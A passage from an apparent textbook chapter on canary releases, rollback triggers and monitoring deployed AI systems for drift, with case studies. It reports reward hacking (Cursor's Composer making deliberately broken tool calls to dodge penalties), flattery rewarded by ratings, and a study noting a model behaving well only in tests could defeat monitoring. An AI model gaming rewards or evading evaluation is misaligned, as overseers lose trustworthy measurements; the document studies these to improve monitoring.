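and stops if the result reaches 20. (*a*! means 1 × 2 × … × *a*.)

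If the versions are equally good, the next failure is as likely to come from one as from the other. The formula's value then changes like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds on which version will fail next. The gambler's average wealth stays at $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the game lasts.

Suppose the candidate has 15 failures and the incumbent has 5. This difference would be significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.04), but the formula gives only 3.2, so the canary continues. At 20 failures to 5, the formula gives 24 and the team stops the canary.

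For the Spanish fault, the company could compare the canary with an equally large group that keeps the incumbent. After one day, the expected counts give these results:

| What the company counts | Candidate | Incumbent | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 520 | 500 | 0.05 |
| Failures in resumed Spanish chats | 25 | 5 | 243 |
| Replies in the wrong language | 30 | 10 | 32 |

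If the company watches all three counts, it should raise the limit from 20 to 60 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. The Spanish slice would still stop the canary on the first day, and the wrong-language count would probably need a few more hours. The test assumes that failures are independent, so a customer who retries the same request ten times should count only once.

Spotify's *Experimentation RFP* notes that methods allowing a look at any time have less power at a given sample size than methods with planned looks. But they can stop a test quickly when a fault is large. At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing, while the company's previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Wrong answers from an AI assistant take longer to detect, because a person or a program has to grade them first.

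If a canary raises no alarm, the release may still have caused harm that the test didn't detect. Netflix's test therefore has a second stopping rule, which ends the test when the data show that any difference between the versions is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose beforehand. This is close to a non-inferiority test, and it gives the team a better reason to expand the release than the absence of an alarm.

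### When users like what harms them

A/B tests usually rely on *proxy measures*, which are quick to collect and stand in for what the team wants to know. Thumbs-up ratings come only from people who click, and they can reward flattery, as they did with GPT-4o. Time spent can rise because an assistant is useful, because it takes too long to get to the point, or because a lonely person finds it hard to stop. Users usually choose between two replies before they know whether the advice works.

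Some teams still treat engagement as the main sign of success. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers A/B tested every model update, mainly measuring the share of people who used the chatbot and how much those people used it on average. Average use can rise simply because casual users leave. Reporting both figures guards against mistaking that rise for an improvement, but neither measures whether people are better off.

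The same signal can also mean opposite things in different products. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) counts a user's return within six hours as engagement. At the online shop, a customer who returns that soon may be asking again because the first answer was wrong. The researchers say their measure doesn't represent users' welfare, and they use it to choose which candidates to try on users, never to approve a launch.

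A model can learn to exploit a proxy if its developer also trains the model on that proxy. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor trained its Composer model on users' reactions. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

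Jackson and colleagues also report slower, more useful measures. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Even these need careful interpretation, because people also stop complaining when they give up on a product.

The online shop could check whether customers had to ask again within a week and whether staff later reversed a refund. A companion chatbot's developer could survey people after two months, including those who had stopped using it. To measure slow effects, a team can keep a small random group on the incumbent for several months after everyone else has moved. It should report results for important groups separately, since *PROXIMA* (2026) warns that a proxy can match the long-term outcome overall but predict the wrong direction of change for some users.

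### Waiting periods and rollback triggers

A waiting period should last at least as long as the slowest important signal takes to appear. The Claude Code caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a 30-minute canary could not have caught it. After that incident, Anthropic promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its model less intelligent.

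Companies expand releases at very different speeds. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to release everywhere, while the hosting company Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users at six hours a stage. The article points out that six hours at 5% is too short to catch a problem that appears only in complaints three weeks later. Long waits are difficult for teams that release every day, because the tests start to overlap. These teams could use long waits only for changes to the model, the main prompt or what the assistant can do.

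The team should write its *rollback triggers* before the release, while nobody yet has a result to defend. The shop's might be:

- If one reply reveals another customer's data, the software restores the incumbent immediately.
- If the sequential test on failed replies reaches 20, with more failures from the candidate, the software restores the incumbent and alerts the team.
- If 5% of replies take longer than 15 seconds for ten minutes, the software does the same.
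- If repeat questions are two points more common than in the incumbent's group after a week, expansion stops and the head of customer service decides.

A false alarm usually does less harm at this stage than a missed fault, so a team could reasonably stop at 10 instead of 20 and accept a 10% risk of a false alarm. In one year, the payments company Stripe automatically rolled back 1,100 of 5,978 releases of its payments software. Its triggers may have worked well or been too sensitive, and paddo notes that Stripe never said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

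A rollback trigger is useful only if the incumbent still works. If the candidate has saved customers' details in a new format that the incumbent can't read, a rollback will cause a second fault. The team should therefore keep both formats working until it is sure it won't need to roll back.

### Actions that a rollback can't undo

If an agent has already emailed or paid the wrong person, restoring the previous version only prevents more mistakes. The company still has to correct the earlier ones, and should prepare a way to do so before the release.

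The shop could begin by letting the candidate propose refunds for staff to approve. It could then allow automatic refunds of up to $50, with an hour's delay so that staff can cancel them, and limit the canary to 100 refunds a day. Even if every refund were wrong and nobody noticed, the shop would lose at most $5,000 a day. It should also record which version took each action, or it may not know which customers to contact.

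Unlike financial losses, some harms have no natural limit. A small canary makes it less likely that an address will leak, but a single leak can still put someone in danger. The shop therefore needs good evidence from offline tests about such faults before any customer takes part.

### Consent and fairness

People in a canary or an A/B test often don't know about it. In March 2026, members of an online forum debated a post by ramoz (2026), *Please do not A/B test my workflow*. One commenter argued that A/B tests aren't inherently wrong, but that greatly reducing a language model's effectiveness for some users is unacceptable. Another objected to A/B testing language models in particular, because the models' results are already hard to reproduce. Someone who relies on an AI tool for work may waste hours looking for their own mistake when the tool has changed.

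The best defence of staged release is that giving an untested version to everyone is also an experiment, with more people at risk and no comparison group. This defence works when a team has good reason to think the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent. It doesn't cover serving a deliberately weakened model to check the live measures, which Breck and colleagues suggest doing. A team that wants to do that should ask for volunteers.

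The need for consent also depends on how the test could affect people. A general notice seems enough for a test of two ways to describe a late parcel. A test of whether a warmer companion chatbot makes lonely users more attached to it seems to need explicit consent, an easy way to leave and a review by someone who doesn't benefit from higher engagement.

Volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and more skilled than other users, so they can't replace a random canary on their own. A team can start with volunteers and then add a random group, tell those users which version they have, and let them switch back. It should also vary which users get a release first. If every release starts in the same small region or with customers on the free plan, the same people always bear the risk.

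Shadow running avoids most of these problems but delays any benefit from correct findings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers hid an AI system's findings from doctors and reviewed them afterwards, so the findings couldn't mislead anyone about a patient's care. But if a hidden system correctly finds a tumour that the doctors missed, the patient doesn't benefit until somebody reads the result. A hospital should decide before such a trial who will check urgent findings, how soon, and when to tell the patient's doctor.

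## Evaluation after launch

Once a rollout reaches everyone, no group of users stays on the incumbent for comparison, and the gate's result begins to go out of date. The argument for continuing to evaluate the system has three premises:

1. A gate's result applies only to the inputs, the system and the graders that the team tested.
2. All of these change after launch.
3. Some failures are too rare to appear in any test that the team can afford before launch.

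If today's inputs, system or graders differ from the ones in the test, the old result no longer describes what users get. Rare failures are another reason to keep evaluating, because the old result never covered them. The online shop's 500 test items have only a 5% chance of including a failure that affects one conversation in 10,000. With 5,000 conversations a month, a customer will encounter that failure about every two months.

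Some systems stay stable for years after launch, so evaluation results have no fixed expiry date. A team can find out whether its own system has stayed stable only by measuring it.

### Objections to continuous evaluation

A pinned version of an AI system can become less reliable after launch, even though nobody changes its weights or settings. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four became less reliable, although their parameters, input definitions and decision thresholds stayed the same. One predicted which patients would soon need intensive care. Its score for ranking patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 before launch to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that, which means its predicted risks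 had become too extreme.

The first of those drops may partly reflect validation data that made the model look too good, but that can't explain why the decline continued. Calibration worsened as more inputs were missing or late, for example when laboratory results were still pending when the prediction was made. Changes in patients' demographics were much less strongly linked to the decline. These are correlations from one organisation, but they show that the data reaching a frozen model can still change.

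Another objection is that monitoring costs money and reduces privacy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops NIST held in 2025, where participants named both as obstacles. Sampling lowers the cost, since the shop can learn a lot from 200 random conversations a week. Tests with invented customers require no real customer data. Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid, though, because engineers sometimes have to read a real conversation to understand a fault. For a small product that can do little harm, user reports and a monthly rerun of the suite may be enough.

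The objection about irreversible harm is stronger, because no alarm can undo the leak of a customer's address. But it is a weak reason to stop monitoring, since finding the first leak can protect the next customer. The shop can also count near misses, such as when its access controls block an attempt to open another customer's account. A rise in near misses may give a warning before any customer is harmed.

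### The Claude serving bugs of 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse, although the model's weights stayed the same.

| Fault | Effect | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Weaker answers from Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | August 25 | September 2 |
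| Compiler fault | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | August 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

After the load-balancing change on August 29, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests rose from 0.8% to a peak of 16% on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

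A setting intended to make the servers faster caused the output corruption. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context.

The compiler fault's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable next word sometimes vanished at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and could identify different words as most probable. On August 26 they deployed a fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable words that sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the shortcut failed could depend on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

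Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The routing error could easily be missed in an average failure rate. If misrouted requests failed ten percentage points more often than others (an invented figure), the overall failure rate would rise by only 1.6 points even in the worst hour, and the shop's 500-item suite would probably not detect the change.

Canary groups were little help either, because the routing fault affected under 1% of requests at first. More than three weeks later, a change that seemed unrelated to quality made it much worse.

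Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Engineers needed those conversations to reproduce the faults. The reports they did have were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

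It was also hard to tell when the incident had ended. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved on September 9. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. It closed the incident on September 17. By then, it had credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that users reach, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. A test that takes the same path as a user's request can reveal a routing error that a test sent straight to a correctly configured server would miss.

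Evaluation after launch has to cover the whole product. In the Claude Code regressions of 2026, the model's servers worked properly, so testing them would not have revealed the faults. Anthropic said afterwards that more of its staff would use exactly the same build as the public.

### Four kinds of drift

*Input drift* is a change in what people send to the system. For example, the shop might start selling furniture and get more questions about delivery. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several ways to detect such changes in medical AI. One of them, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), adds up small deviations over time:

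new total = max(0, old total + this week's share − usual share − allowance).

Suppose 30% of the shop's chats are normally about delivery. The shop sets an allowance of one point for ordinary variation and an alarm at a total of five. If the share rises to 32%, the total grows by about one a week and sets off the alarm after roughly six weeks. An alarm triggered only when a single week's share was four points above normal would take about 14 weeks on average.

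*System drift* is a change in anything that produces the answers, including changes that a provider makes without telling its customers. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To detect system drift, a team can send the same fixed items to the live service at regular intervals and compare the results with those from release day. An A/A test shows how much difference to expect by chance.

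*Grader drift* occurs when the same reply starts to get a different grade, perhaps because a provider updated the grading model or new staff are stricter. A team can detect it by keeping several hundred graded replies and regrading them each month. When Kaplan had one model score 600 stored replies twice, 98.5% got the same label, so about nine changed. If the shop tried this and 40 labels changed, 35 of them from fail to pass, its grader would have become more lenient, and without this check the shop might think its assistant had improved.

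The *standard of a good answer* can drift as well. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, an answer of "30 days" is no longer correct. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits. Its score for ranking patients was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions they used. The model showed no drift during the five-and-a-half-month study, but its score could drop immediately if a hospital switched definitions.

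People who know the current rules can detect this kind of drift by relabeling a sample of old answers without seeing the earlier labels. Recording which version of the policy each test item depends on also helps, because it shows which items to review when the policy changes.

### A health-risk algorithm that lost precision

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the algorithm's original formula to the records of more than five million patients a year and flagged the 10% with the highest scores as high-risk. Of the patients flagged at the end of 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged at the end of 2020. The researchers estimate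 that this drift added 18,288 false alarms.

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Based on the published counts, it was 89.87% in both years, because a fall in correct alarms exactly offset a rise in correct decisions not to flag someone.

Those counts also suggest that the algorithm ranked patients almost as well as before. The share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, probably in part because the pandemic kept people away from hospitals. With fewer cases and 10% of patients still flagged, the algorithm's precision would have dropped to about 14.4% even if it had caught the same proportion of cases as in 2016. Kolla and colleagues also found that its risk estimates had become inaccurate for the patients at highest risk.

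Nineteen inputs shifted noticeably, including telehealth use and hospital stays, so an input alarm would probably have gone off. But when the researchers retrained the algorithm without the inputs they had linked to the drift, precision declined just as much. An input alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how to fix the problem.

The false alarms also distorted the share of high-risk patients who received palliative care. That share fell only from 2.9% to 2.8% between 2018 and 2020, which would have looked normal to a manager watching that figure alone, but the proportion of those recipients whom the algorithm had wrongly flagged rose from 61% to 69%.

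The researchers found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but that would not have been a good reason to stop checking before the pandemic.

### Detecting changed dispositions

A model's behavior can drift as well as its accuracy. In October 2026, Kaplan published a method for detecting changes in a language model's *dispositions*, its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests. Thirty questions test whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions comes in six wordings. A further 35 requests test whether the model refuses to help with clear harm.

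Kaplan created drift of known strength to find out what the method could detect. Kaplan further trained each version of a model on 6,000 medical questions, with a chosen share of subtly harmful answers, then compared its replies, question by question, with those of a version trained only on correct answers to the same questions. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful advice from that of further training. The error calculation treats the six wordings as one question, because their answers tend to agree.

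The table shows how many percentage points less often Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, turned down extra resources or influence:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the method could detect a drop of about three points, and it detected none until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, it was less precise, so the 4.7-point drop could be noise, but the larger drops are clear. Readings of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the drop at a 75% harmful share from 21 points to 5.

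A test with reasoning on is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves with reasoning off. A company that shortens reasoning to save money could expose a change that its tests had missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, and reporting any "no change" result with the largest change the test could have missed. At 75% with reasoning on, that limit was about three points, though differences between servers could add about three more.

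An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven dispositions, the overall score showed no clear change, even though the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan studied two small models and caused their drift deliberately. The study didn't test closed models or updates by providers. The questions were also rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like test questions, so a model that deliberately behaved well in tests could defeat the method.

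### Finding unknown faults from users' reactions

Fixed questions can reveal only changes that somebody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI looks for changes nobody thought to test for. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations from people whose settings allow it and looks for cases where the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether the assistant did something wrong that might explain the change. Models then group the cases to find common patterns.

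In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant. The mistake became obvious only when the user complained about the lost data. In another case, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and left the user waiting for hours. It also annoyed someone by ending eight replies in a row with the same kind of question, though each reply would have looked harmless in a single-reply test.

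Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Checking them is useful, but it may miss most violations. Suppose that mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of those and 1% of the others contain a violation. In 10,000 conversations, a team that checked only the 1,000 in which mood worsened would find at most 20 of the 110 violations. The team therefore also needs to check a random sample.

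The results also depend on the quality of the judge. GPT-5 detected faults better than the older o3 and o1 models, and its severity ratings were closer to human experts'. The method also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's.

The main weakness of a search guided by mood is that it can miss harmful answers that people enjoy, such as the flattery of April 2025. Sheahan says that mood is used only to guide the search and isn't a target for the model.

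### A working routine

The shop could combine these methods as follows:

- *Fixed tests.* Every hour, a program sends 50 items through the public website, as a customer would. Some resume an old chat or use Spanish.
- *Graded samples.* Each week, an automated grader scores 200 random conversations, and staff check some of its grades. If the team forecast its failure rates before release, the same sample shows how accurate the forecasts were.
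- *User reports.* A button lets customers report a bad answer and agree to let staff read the conversation. The software attaches the time, the server and the version of each part of the system.
- *Alarms.* Each measure has a limit and a written response. For measures that the team checks continually, the sequential tests used for canaries keep false alarms under control.
- *An owner.* One named person receives the alarms, has a deputy and can restore the previous version without asking anyone.

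If the grader normally flags 5% of conversations, or ten in a weekly sample of 200, an alarm set to go off at 19 or more flags would go off by chance about once every three years. If the flag rate doubled, the alarm would have a 64% chance of going off in the first week and an 87% chance of going off by the end of the second.

Alarm limits that are too close together can be useless. In its sepsis prediction tests, *AEGIS*, a system for overseeing medical AI, used a fixed set of 4,067 patients. It required a clinical review if the model caught less than 66% of sepsis cases and rejected the model below 65%. Even if half of the patients had sepsis, the standard error of that percentage would be about one point, so chance could easily determine whether the model was reviewed or rejected.

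The team should also put every change to the system, including changes to load balancing, on the same timeline as the complaints. In August 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints to changes in its system.

The owner matters because an alarm achieves nothing if everyone expects someone else to respond. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* names this danger in its title. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that it was unclear what would happen after somebody detected a problem. The EU will legally require a monitoring plan for high-risk systems.

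### From an incident to a test item

An incident after launch can improve a gate. A fault in Claude inserted stray characters into some replies, so an answer to a question in English could contain a Thai greeting. Anthropic removed the faulty setting, then added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, so a similar fault can now stop a release.

A test based on such a complaint has to specify an English question that calls for an English answer, because a check that rejected all Thai text would fail a correct translation. The test also needs enough replies, which by the 3/*n* rule means about 3,000 for a fault that affects one reply in 1,000. Those replies have to come from every type of server, because this fault affected only one type. Before adding the item, the team should confirm that the broken version fails it and the repaired version passes. A check on characters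 would still miss the syntax errors that the same setting caused in code.

A suite built only from incidents is lopsided because it leaves out failures that nobody reported. For example, a customer who believes a wrong answer may never complain. Participants in the NIST workshops said that automatic surveys may get answers only from unhappy people, and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

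Such a suite also gives an unfair comparison. Suppose the shop's incumbent and candidate each handle 85% of requests correctly, with a churn of 8%, meaning that exactly one of them succeeds on 8% of requests. Because their success rates are equal, the candidate succeeds and the incumbent fails on half of those, or 4% of all requests. If the suite contains only the incumbent's failures, which are 15% of requests, the candidate scores 27% and the incumbent scores zero, although they are equally good. Once engineers have repaired the incumbent until it passes every item, the suite favors the incumbent instead, because the next candidate can at best tie.

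The shop should therefore keep a regularly refreshed random sample of ordinary requests and report results on the incident items separately. For each incident item, it should also add one that tests for the opposite mistake. If the shop adds items for refunds the assistant wrongly paid but not for refunds it wrongly denied, a candidate that refuses every refund will get a perfect score on those items.
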